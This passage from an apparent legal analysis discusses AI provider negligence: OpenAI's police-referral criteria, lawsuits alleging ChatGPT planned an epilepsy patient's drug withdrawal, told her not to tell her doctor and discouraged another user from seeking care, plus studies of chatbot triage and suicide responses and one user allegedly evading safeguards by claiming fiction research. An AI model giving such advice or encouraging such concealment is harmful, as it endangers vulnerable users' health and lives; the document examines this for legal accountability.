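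In its letter of 26 February 2026, OpenAI announced looser criteria. It said it would take into account that a dangerous user may never tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. It also promised direct contact with the Canadian authorities and better detection of banned users who return. It said it would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria. By April, OpenAI was saying it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". "Notify" is firmer than "may refer", and a risk is easier to establish than a plan, but the wording still includes "imminent".

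The admission about the June 2025 account looks damaging, but the federal evidence rule on later improvements may prevent the jury from hearing it. What OpenAI knew in June 2025 and what its reviewers advised will matter more.

OpenAI can also change the threshold again at any time. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that nobody checks AI companies' safety systems except those who profit from the technology. Marple wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. Owen and Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, argue for bringing chatbots under Canadian online safety legislation. Until a legislature acts, a provider's published policy may be the closest thing to a standard that a plaintiff can cite. The policy looks more like an undertaking if the company promises to notify the police than if it says only that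 it may, although strangers who never read the policy would struggle to show that they relied on it.

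## Judging harmful medical advice

A user hurt by an assistant's wrong medical advice has a simpler claim than a stranger whom a user attacks, because the injured user's claim needs no exception to the no-rescue rule. Plaintiffs brought two such suits against OpenAI in San Francisco in 2026.

### The epilepsy suit

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy and took the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine. In November 2025 she learned that Amazon would lay her off, which gave her until mid-February to find a job that would let her stay in the United States. She worried that the drug was affecting her speech. According to 凤凰网's *亚马逊前华人女工程师疑按照ChatGPT指示，自行减少抗癫痫药物后猝死* (2026), a Chinese-language account based largely on reporting by *The New York Times*, she asked ChatGPT in January about cutting her daily dose from 400 to 300 milligrams before interviews. It told her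 this was reasonable and achievable, and when she asked more questions, it planned even lower doses.

Her parents sued on 27 October. They allege that ChatGPT's plan cut her dose from 400 milligrams to zero in 25 days. They also allege that it described her symptoms as part of recovery and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

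According to the chat logs, Wan raised concerns about the reduction at least 158 times. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that she talk to a doctor, but usually did not. In early February she went silent for at least two minutes during a phone call with her father, possibly because of a seizure. When she described this to ChatGPT the next day, it told her not to worry too much about her health. She died on 12 February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

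Wan's neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, said in an interview that, given her history, he would not have considered a reduction. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had removed GPT-4o, the model involved, from its consumer apps on 13 February. It added that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations. This does not justify what ChatGPT told Wan, though it may reassure current users.

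The parents also allege that ChatGPT's safeguards are weaker in Chinese, the language Wan often used, and that OpenAI did not warn her of this. 凤凰网 reports this only as an allegation. Experts could test the claim about safeguards fairly easily by asking the model the same questions in both languages.

### The embolism suit

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued on 22 July 2026. He alleges that he spent months asking ChatGPT about dizziness and unstable blood pressure, and that at first it told him to see a physician. According to the complaint, as summarised in EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*, ChatGPT later stopped telling him this, recommended specific drug regimens and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who wanted him to get help.

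Winters says that he had symptoms of a pulmonary embolism for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. Quartz (2026) reports an allegation that ChatGPT told him to rest in a recliner and said he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) quotes a message that described his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery" as "exactly what's buying your future". Winters survived, so unlike Wan he can tell a jury what he believed and why he stayed at home.

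OpenAI's public answer is that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*.

### False information that causes physical harm

Under Section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who carelessly gives another person false information is liable if that person reasonably relies on it and is physically harmed as a result. The speaker can be careless in failing to check the information or in how they convey it.

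The Supreme Court of California applied the rule in *Garcia v. Superior Court* (1990), a case unrelated to Megan Garcia's suit. A parolee had killed a woman named Morales. The plaintiffs alleged that his parole officer had carelessly told her she was safe, which led her to take fewer precautions. The court said no special relationship was needed, because only claims about a failure to act require one. A plaintiff who can point to a false statement therefore avoids most of the difficulties that *Nally* creates.

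Omissions can make a statement false. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), former employers had written glowing references for a school administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. He allegedly molested a pupil at his next school. The California Supreme Court treated the references as misleading half-truths and allowed the pupil's claim to proceed. Reassuring Wan about her symptoms without mentioning the danger of seizures would be a similar half-truth.

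Section 311 applies only to physical harm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania explained in 2024 that § 552 governs financial loss. The distinction helps users of free assistants, because the commentary on § 311 allows liability for information given free of charge, while § 552 is mostly limited to information given in the course of business.

In the spreadsheet conversation, § 311 covers the false reassurance in version B but not the silence in version A.

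A provider can cite *Winter*, the mushroom case, in which the court also held that the publisher had no duty to check its author's facts. The argument is weaker for an assistant because it tailors its advice to one reader.

### When reliance is reasonable

A jury usually decides whether the user's reliance on the advice was reasonable. The answer depends on what the user knew, how authoritative the source seemed and how easily the user could have checked the advice.

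OpenAI's best argument against Wan's parents is that she had a neurologist and could have asked him. But if ChatGPT advised her to keep the plan from her doctor, it discouraged the check that OpenAI says she should have made. Her 158 expressions of concern support both sides, because they suggest that she never fully trusted the plan, but also that she kept asking and kept receiving enough reassurance to continue.

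Winters has a similar difficulty because people close to him were urging him to get care. Reliance is even harder to defend when the user wanted help with something obviously risky. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a suit over the death of Samuel Nelson, a student who overdosed after ChatGPT allegedly recommended a mixture of drugs. A young man asking how to take drugs more safely is especially likely to be hurt by a wrong answer, but jurors may still think Nelson should have known better.

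California juries can also reduce damages in proportion to a user's own carelessness, so a negligence case can succeed even if the user was partly to blame.

### What a disclaimer does

A disclaimer that ChatGPT is no substitute for a doctor makes it less reasonable to rely on its advice, but the disclaimer has less effect as the advice gets more personal. Readers can easily apply a general warning to a general answer. But a schedule that sets one patient's dose for tomorrow, based on her history and today's symptoms, implies that its author has considered her case. When specific advice contradicts a general warning, most people will follow the advice.

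The warnings have also become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) reports that when successive language models were given medical questions, the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from about 26 per cent in 2022 to under 1 per cent in 2025. Winters alleges a similar decline within his own conversations. If he is right, OpenAI can hardly rely on the early advice to see a physician, because a patient could reasonably take its disappearance as a sign that the danger had passed.

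Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited people from using its services to provide tailored medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. OpenAI can cite this rule in its defense, but the rule could also hurt its case, because a jury may ask why the company forbids what its product allegedly did for Wan on request.

### Whose standard applies

To prove carelessness under § 311, a plaintiff needs a standard to measure the advice against.

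Winters' lawyers want a doctor's standard to apply. Matthew Bergman, who represents him, says in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that a physician who gave such advice would be guilty of malpractice. Under § 299A of the Second Restatement, anyone who undertakes to provide professional services must have the skill normal in that profession, unless they represent that they have more or less. OpenAI will say that "not a doctor" is such a representation. Winters can reply that ChatGPT represented the opposite when it diagnosed him and recommended drugs.

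*A careful layperson's standard.* This standard would suit a company that sells a general tool, and it is stricter than it sounds. A sensible friend with no medical training would have told Wan to ring the neurologist instead of planning her withdrawal from her medicine. On the facts alleged, ChatGPT fails both standards in her case, so the court may not have to choose between them. The choice matters more where only medical training would reveal the danger. A friend might not connect Winters' dizziness with a blood clot, but would be unlikely to talk him out of going to hospital.

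Ryan Abbott, in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), proposes judging a computer's act as if a person had done it, once computers are safer than people at the task. A jury would then judge the assistant's reply rather than its programming. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury instead examines the provider's conduct, including how the provider tested the system and what it did about known errors. Examining the provider's conduct avoids treating software as a doctor or a friend, but it makes the case more expensive because the plaintiff needs internal documents and experts.

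The layperson's standard is probably the best minimum, with a higher standard when the provider advertises medical ability or the assistant does a clinician's work, such as setting doses. An assistant with more medical knowledge than any layperson should arguably have to use it. But a provider could then face more liability for training a more knowledgeable model, even if that model hurt fewer people.

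### Is it unlicensed practice of medicine?

Both suits accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence. California's Business and Professions Code makes it a crime for an unlicensed person to diagnose, treat or prescribe for any ailment, and a dose schedule for a named patient looks a lot like prescribing. The maximum fine is $10,000.

The claim faces several obstacles. The statute refers to a person, so the plaintiffs have to attribute the software's replies to OpenAI. California also generally bars ordinary corporations from practising medicine, so OpenAI could not obtain a licence. If every personal answer about health counted as practising medicine, the company would have to block a large share of ordinary questions, including many that a relative or a pharmacist answers every day.

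Courts have faced a similar problem with legal advice. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed the sale of *How to Avoid Probate!*, a do-it-yourself book, because its author was not advising any particular person. But in 1999 a federal court in Texas held that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from the user's answers, was practising law. The Texas legislature quickly changed the statute, and an appeal court set the ruling aside. An assistant is closer to the program than to the book. The insurer in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* argues that an AI practised law, but National Law Review notes that a court could decide the insurer's separate claim for abuse of process without deciding whether an AI can do so.

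Even a plaintiff who wins this argument may gain little. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), an unlicensed chiropractor allegedly paralysed a patient. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove negligence, because only poor treatment could have hurt the patient, but it held the chiropractor to the standard of licensed practitioners. New York later changed the rule about the missing licence by statute. Wan's parents could use the rule about the standard of care to argue that the advice should be judged by a doctor's standard, but they would still have to prove that it was bad and contributed to her death. Newer state laws against AI systems posing as licensed clinicians do not depend on what counts as practising medicine.

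Legislators can also authorise software to do medical work. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew routine prescriptions, with doctors checking the first renewals in each class of drug. ChatGPT had no such authorisation or supervision when it allegedly planned Wan's doses.

### When software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks many medical devices before companies can sell them. Under federal law, a product is a device if its maker *intends* it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The agency's guidance on mobile apps gives the example of an app that switches on a phone's light. The app isn't a device if the maker offers it for general illumination, but the same app may be one if the maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients.

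FDA rules let the agency infer how a company intends its product to be used from the product's advertising, design and distribution. Since 2021 the rules have said that a company's knowledge of an unapproved use is not enough by itself to establish that intent. A general-purpose assistant therefore usually falls outside medical device law. OpenAI, for example, knows that people ask ChatGPT about their medicines, but it offers ChatGPT for almost any purpose.

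The intended-use rule is therefore much narrower than product liability, where a maker is responsible for any use it should have foreseen. A provider that the FDA can't regulate can still be liable to Wan's parents. It may even be worse off in court than the maker of a device with FDA premarket approval, because that approval blocks many state-law claims.

In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents, loosening its oversight in both. One covers *clinical decision support*, which is software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. Congress has exempted some of this software from the rules for medical devices, but only if it advises health professionals who can check its reasoning, so the exemption doesn't cover ChatGPT when a patient uses it at home. Under the revised guidance, the FDA generally won't enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only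 one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption. The other document covers wellness products and lets wearables report measurements such as blood pressure without FDA review in more cases.

Neither document is mainly about general-purpose assistants. When the FDA issued them, Marty Makary, then its head, said the agency did not plan to police products that simply provide information, and gave ChatGPT as an example.

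### Does ChatGPT Health change the answer?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, a day after the FDA released the revised guidance. It is a separate section of ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and fitness apps, get help understanding test results, and prepare for appointments. OpenAI says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

That sentence isn't decisive, because the FDA can also consider a product's design. In July 2025 it sent a warning letter to Whoop, which sold a wristband that estimated blood pressure and called this a wellness feature. The agency wrote that measuring blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high blood pressure. The same argument could apply to a product that explains what a user's blood tests may mean.

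ChatGPT Health will probably stay unregulated for now. The FDA has relaxed its position on wearables like Whoop's, and for years it has chosen not to enforce its rules on apps that match symptoms to possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. These are policies rather than exemptions, so a later commissioner could reverse them. It would be much harder to argue that a feature that set doses was only providing information.

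European law also uses the manufacturer's intended purpose to decide whether software is a medical device, but it regulates software that qualifies more strictly. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs certification by an outside body.

The launch of ChatGPT Health has a more immediate effect in an American negligence case. A company that invites people to upload their medical records can't plausibly call health questions incidental, and it will find it harder to argue that it should be held to a layperson's standard of care. Quartz reports that Winters wants the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, although he fell ill before it launched.

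### What happened when the public used chatbots for medical decisions

Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, ran the most informative experiment on lay users, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever source they normally would at home.

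When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing the level of care.

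The transcripts help to explain the gap. Users often left out important symptoms. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their answers. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

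The participants were healthy people working from a script. Someone in real pain might describe it better or might panic. All three models date from 2024.

### ChatGPT Health's emergency triage

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested the model without lay users. Clinicians wrote 60 cases across 21 areas of medicine. The researchers collected 960 responses by running each case in 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms.

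ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 per cent of the emergencies. It recognised classic ones such as stroke, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to get assessed within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care, when the patient's family or friends minimised the problem. Its crisis messages for suicidal patients were also inconsistent, appearing more reliably when the patient described no method than when they described one.

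OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people normally use the product. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026) gives that objection some support. It tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios. Accuracy rose by 6.4 percentage points when the models received natural messages instead of exam-style questions. In one case, three models mostly failed when forced to pick a lettered option but recommended emergency care every time when they answered in their own words. The 52 per cent figure may therefore be too high for real conversations, but the 2026 paper didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so it doesn't show that the product is safe.

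Newer models seem to know more about medicine. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 simulated health conversations, GPT-4o scored 32 per cent and the later o3 scored 60 per cent in 2025. Physicians wrote the marking criteria, but no patient had to act on the answers. Better medical knowledge alone might not help users like those in the Oxford study much, since they did badly with models that already named the right condition 95 per cent of the time.

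### Model errors and user errors

Providers will cite the Oxford results to argue that users cause many of the failures. If someone never mentions a stiff neck, the model can't take it into account. The control group's results also help providers, because they suggest that a user without a chatbot might have made the same wrong decision.

Some of what looks like user error is due to the assistant's design. Laypeople predictably describe symptoms badly, so an assistant that works only with a perfect description is a poor product for them. Doctors expect patients to leave things out, so they ask about what is missing. A provider can train its assistant to do the same and to put the most urgent possibility first.

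The argument about user error is weak in the Wan and Winters suits as alleged. Wan described her dose, symptoms and fears, and followed the schedule she received. Winters reported his symptoms for months. Both allege that they supplied the important facts and got bad answers. An average from 1,298 volunteers is little help in deciding whether ChatGPT's answers caused the harm to either of them.

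## Working out what reasonable care requires

A plaintiff who establishes a duty still has to prove that the provider breached it. No jury has yet decided what a reasonable AI provider would do when a user is in danger, so lawyers have to argue from older negligence cases and from tests of how assistants behave.

### The Hand formula

The usual starting point is a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke away from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its ropes. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge and sank it. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had been ashore for 21 hours without an excuse.

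In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the court had to decide whether the company responsible for a barge that sank had also been careless. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss if it happens (L). It was fair to require the company to keep a bargee on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, so the company had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

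Hand used algebra only to "bring this notion into relief", and judges normally instruct jurors to consider what a reasonable person would do instead. The formula is still useful for identifying which quantity the two sides disagree about. P has to be the amount by which the precaution would reduce the probability of harm, since it isn't careless to omit a precaution that would not have helped.

### An invented example

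The figures in this example are invented. A provider's software flags conversations that suggest a risk of suicide, and paying someone to review each one costs $10. Review would prevent one death for every 2,000 flagged conversations. If the court values a death at $10 million, P times L is $5,000 per conversation. The burden is only $10, so a provider that skips the review looks plainly careless.

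That calculation leaves out what the reviewers do next. Suppose that for every 2,000 flagged conversations, they send someone to check on 100 users, one of whom would otherwise have died. The other 99 get an unnecessary visit, which costs each of them $5,000 in distress, lost work or a night in hospital. Those false alarms add about $248 to the cost of each flagged conversation. Some users may also stop confiding in the assistant once they know strangers might read their messages, and so miss the help its replies would have given them.

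| What the court counts | Burden per flagged conversation | P times L | Is skipping the review careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay only | $10 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Pay and false alarms | about $258 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Pay and false alarms, but the visits prevent only one in 20 of the deaths | about $258 | $250 | No |
| Pay, false alarms and one extra death per 2,000 flags among users who stop confiding | about $5,258 | $5,000 | No |

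Reviewers' pay hardly affects the result. Even if reviewers were paid $1,000 a conversation, skipping the review would still be careless in the second row. A provider therefore has a weak case if it argues that staff are too expensive, but a strong one if it has evidence that its visits don't work or that they drive users away. Such evidence is scarce, and the closest is probably Edwards's estimate that duties on therapists raised homicides, which concerns different people and a different danger.

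A better reply within the chat avoids most of these costs because nobody else is involved. If including an emergency number costs one cent in computing and irritates the user by ten cents' worth, the formula requires including it whenever doing so would prevent more than about one death in 90 million such replies. Training an assistant to notice the danger costs much more, but the provider spreads that cost over all its users. If the provider owed the man with the spreadsheet a duty, version A, where the assistant ignores his overdose, is very hard to defend on this test. Version C does better, but putting the number first and telling him to call before doing anything else would have cost no more.

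### How often users are in danger

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week respectively. Among a billion users, the same rates would give 1.5 million and 700,000.

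OpenAI does not seem to have published newer estimates of either rate, though it warned that the published ones could change materially as its methods improved. It has to accept some false positives for its detector to catch enough real cases. The same person can also count in both groups.

Health questions in general are far more common, making up about 5 per cent of all ChatGPT messages according to an OpenAI figure cited in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

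The figures on suicidal users are not a measure of P, because most people who talk about suicide do not die by it. Sam Altman guessed that 1,500 people who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT die by it each week. Compared with the 1.2 million users who showed explicit signs, that is roughly one death for every 800. Both numbers are rough, and nobody knows how many of those deaths a provider could have prevented. The invented rate of one in 2,000 could easily be ten times too high, but even then P times L would be $500, still more than the $258 in the second row.

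### Early tests of crisis response

Researchers were testing phone assistants on emergencies years before ChatGPT. In *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health*, Miner, Milstein and colleagues (2016) put nine questions and statements to Apple's Siri, Google Now, Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana on 68 phones. Siri and Google Now answered "I want to commit suicide" with a helpline number, and Cortana ran a web search. Only Cortana offered a hotline in response to "I was raped". One of S Voice's replies to "My head hurts" was "It's on your shoulders", and only Siri referred a user who reported a heart attack to emergency services.

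The companies had sold these assistants for tasks such as setting alarms and finding restaurants. But after a leading medical journal published the results, a company selling a general-purpose assistant could hardly claim that it hadn't considered emergencies.

In October 2024 a team led by RAND, an American research institute, tested three chatbots more systematically. Clinicians rated 30 questions about suicide by how likely a direct answer was to enable a death. The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times, using what 404 Media describes as access through cloud services for developers.

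None of the three chatbots directly answered any question in the riskiest group, according to Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025). Below that level, they were not consistently more willing to answer less risky questions. ChatGPT answered 78 per cent of high-risk questions directly but only 73 per cent of low-risk ones, while Gemini would not even say which American state has the highest suicide rate. A later review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found a similar pattern across four studies, in which chatbots performed adequately at the extremes of risk but failed in between. The spreadsheet remark falls in that middle range, because the man doesn't say whether he meant to take an overdose.

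### Tests of newer models

In March 2026 a follow-up study led by RAND put the same 30 questions to five newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cantor and colleagues compared 30,000 responses, half from the consumer apps and half through developer access, the connection that businesses use to build a model into their own products. The apps directly answered the riskiest questions 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 24.8 per cent through developer access. For the next-riskiest questions, the figures were 48.4 and 80.1 per cent.

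A direct answer can be appropriate, since someone who asks for advice about suicidal thoughts ought to get some. Cantor and colleagues add that a refusal can itself do harm by leaving the person without help, so a provider that refuses everything hasn't necessarily taken reasonable care. Tone also matters, and Miner and colleagues cite evidence that callers to suicide hotlines were five times more likely to hang up on helpers whom independent raters judged less empathetic.

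Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published a much larger test of whole conversations in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of models from eight developers, and used automated judges to score the replies on 14 behaviours it had defined with clinicians. The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 per cent of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These figures are not estimates of how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the users were simulated and Transluce chose many difficult cases.

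Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, some models still helped write farewell notes. In Version A of the spreadsheet conversation, the assistant makes the same type of mistake by completing the task while overlooking how the user is doing.

Transluce also found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than developer access. That seems to conflict with Cantor and colleagues' results. The methods may explain the difference, because a filter that stops one blunt question can easily miss a danger that emerges over many messages.

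### What the companies' own tests show

Providers publish some of their own results, often in a *system card*, a safety report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's October 2025 update of GPT-5 gave the desired reply in 91 per cent of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent. For psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the score rose from 27 to 92 per cent. Automated graders produced these scores, but clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o also found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm.

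The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If experts disagree that often, a provider can fairly argue that many borderline replies are within the range of reasonable care. That argument doesn't apply to version B, since no competent clinician would tell a man to sleep off a dangerous overdose.

Newer models do not always improve on older ones. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, the Instant version scored 88 per cent on mental health, down from 94 per cent for its predecessor. In June 2026 Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with them on its own site, claude.ai, by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. In September Anthropic called the safety results for Mythos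 5.1 mixed. OpenAI, by contrast, says GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when the danger emerges only from context, and that it refuses fewer harmless requests.

A system card can help either side in court. Anthropic's June report shows that the company tested its models, found a problem and addressed it for users of its own app, which is roughly what careful companies do. The report also proves that Anthropic knew of the problem. The correction was apparently easy to make, so an injured user of another company's product built on the same model could ask why they did not get it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises the company for reporting the decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline. That is a fair complaint about communication, but it does not show that Anthropic was careless in fixing the problem.

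### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. One cause is that a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has already gone along with a user's despair, it is more likely to do so again. The signs of danger may also be spread over weeks, in messages that look harmless individually. A determined user also has time to find a wording that gets past the safeguards, as Adam Raine allegedly did by calling his questions research for fiction.

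More replies also give the assistant more chances to fail. Suppose 1 per cent of replies to a user in danger are bad and failures are independent. A user who receives 200 replies then has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one bad one. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true figure would differ, but a 99 per cent score on single questions is still a poor guide to how the assistant will perform over months of conversation.

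OpenAI designed its hardest tests to reproduce the problem. They are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, which the new model has to recover from. OpenAI also estimated that its October 2025 models remained more than 95 per cent reliable on a separate set of long conversations, which it picked because they were likely to go wrong.

OpenAI has described both the weakness and a way to test for it, so a provider that still tests only single messages would struggle to defend that as reasonable. Anthropic points out that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right response is not always clear, so we should expect some wrong answers even from a careful provider. But this ambiguity also makes it more important to test whole conversations, because earlier messages may resolve it.

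### Does following industry custom satisfy the duty?

A provider will want to show the jury that its assistant did what every other assistant does. Courts admit such evidence but do not treat it as decisive. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. With working radio receivers, the tugs' masters would have heard the forecast and sheltered in time. Only one tug line supplied its crews with radios, so the tugs' owner could say it had followed the usual practice.

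Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Since some operators had thought radios necessary, the court could say that those operators were right and the others too slack.

Custom can also help a plaintiff. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (Fuchsberg, 1982), a man was hurt by the ordinary glass in a bathtub enclosure after shatterproof glass had started to become standard. New York's highest court held that a jury could use the custom as evidence of carelessness, as long as it also found the custom reasonable.

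Assistants already commonly refer suicidal users to a crisis line. In Cantor and colleagues' test, 74 per cent of the apps' direct answers to the two riskiest groups of questions included a referral. A provider whose assistant never offers one would therefore struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

More ambitious precautions are like the radios of 1928 in that some companies have them and others may not. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had started to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it said apply safety rules more consistently. OpenAI also has Trusted Contact, which alerts a person the user has chosen. A plaintiff suing one of OpenAI's rivals can cite both to show that such precautions are feasible.

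But Hand noted that an adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. The same is probably true of routing a conversation to another of the company's own models. No one can say that of Trusted Contact until OpenAI publishes how often the alerts help and how often they are false, so a court that required every provider to offer such a feature now would be guessing.

### What the providers' own rules require

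OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. Under the late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm to the user or someone else. It should offer safety information and encourage the person to get help, but act only within the conversation and not contact the authorities itself. The company's reviewers handle any alerts to relatives or the police. The October 2025 revision also calls for closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk.

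The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement than on rules, but it lists a few protections that business customers cannot override. One is that Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when life is at risk. The constitution also lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. This exception is sensible because people who get the same advice after every sad remark will probably stop reading it.

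Neither document lets business customers switch off the basic duty. Under the Model Spec, neither businesses nor users can override the rule on imminent harm. If an accounting firm builds a spreadsheet helper on one of these models and instructs it to discuss nothing but spreadsheets, the helper should still respond to an overdose.

Version A would break both sets of rules. Version C arguably meets the wording of Anthropic's rules, since the man gets an emergency number, but it does not meet OpenAI's because the assistant never encourages him to use it.

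The documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the instructions on claude.ai made the model handle harmful requests better than it did through developer access without a system prompt. The accounting firm's customers might therefore get less protection than the constitution calls for, unless the firm adds safety instructions.

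### Does breaking its own rules prove breach?

Plaintiffs will put these documents in front of the jury. A published rule shows that the company foresaw the danger and thought a response was feasible, so it will struggle to dispute the probability of harm (P) or the burden of preventing it (B). In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court allowed jurors to consider the police department's own safety rules as evidence of what due care required, though not as conclusive proof.

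New York is more cautious about using a company's internal rules to prove negligence. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman sued after another audience member fell on her in the darkened theatre, relying on the opera house's internal rules for ushers. The state's highest court held that breaking an internal rule that demands more than ordinary care is not negligence. Otherwise a company could reduce its liability by lowering its own standards. AI providers would have the same incentive, and they could easily replace a clear promise about emergencies with a vague one.

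A provider would have a weak claim to that protection for the rule about emergency information. The rule requires a sentence or two when someone may be dying, and the provider would struggle to persuade a jury that this is more than ordinary care. It could argue much more credibly that an aspiration to notice every indirect sign of distress goes beyond ordinary care.

A single bad reply still doesn't prove that the company was careless. Language models produce some wrong answers however well their makers train them, and in a negligence case the jury judges the company's conduct. Suppose two providers publish the same rule and both assistants ignore the man's overdose. One provider had tested thousands of similar remarks, corrected the failures it found and tested again after each update. The other had seen its assistant ignore one such remark in five and released it anyway. The plaintiff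 needs the test results and the emails about the release to show whether his provider acted like the first or the second.

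## Testing the defences: causation, misuse, free speech and platform immunity

A provider is liable only if its carelessness caused the injury. It can also argue that the user misused the assistant, that the First Amendment protects what the assistant wrote, or that federal law shields online services from the claim.

### The tests for factual causation

California courts ask whether the carelessness was a *substantial factor* in the harm, rather than using the traditional *but-for* test. The state's Supreme Court preferred the "substantial factor" wording in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned on a lake outing with a friend's family. The jury found the friend's parents careless but decided they were not the "proximate cause" of his death. The court thought that phrase misled jurors into looking for the nearest or main cause. *AI Companies Could Be Liable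 for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* cites *Mitchell* for the causation test in the ChatGPT deaths.

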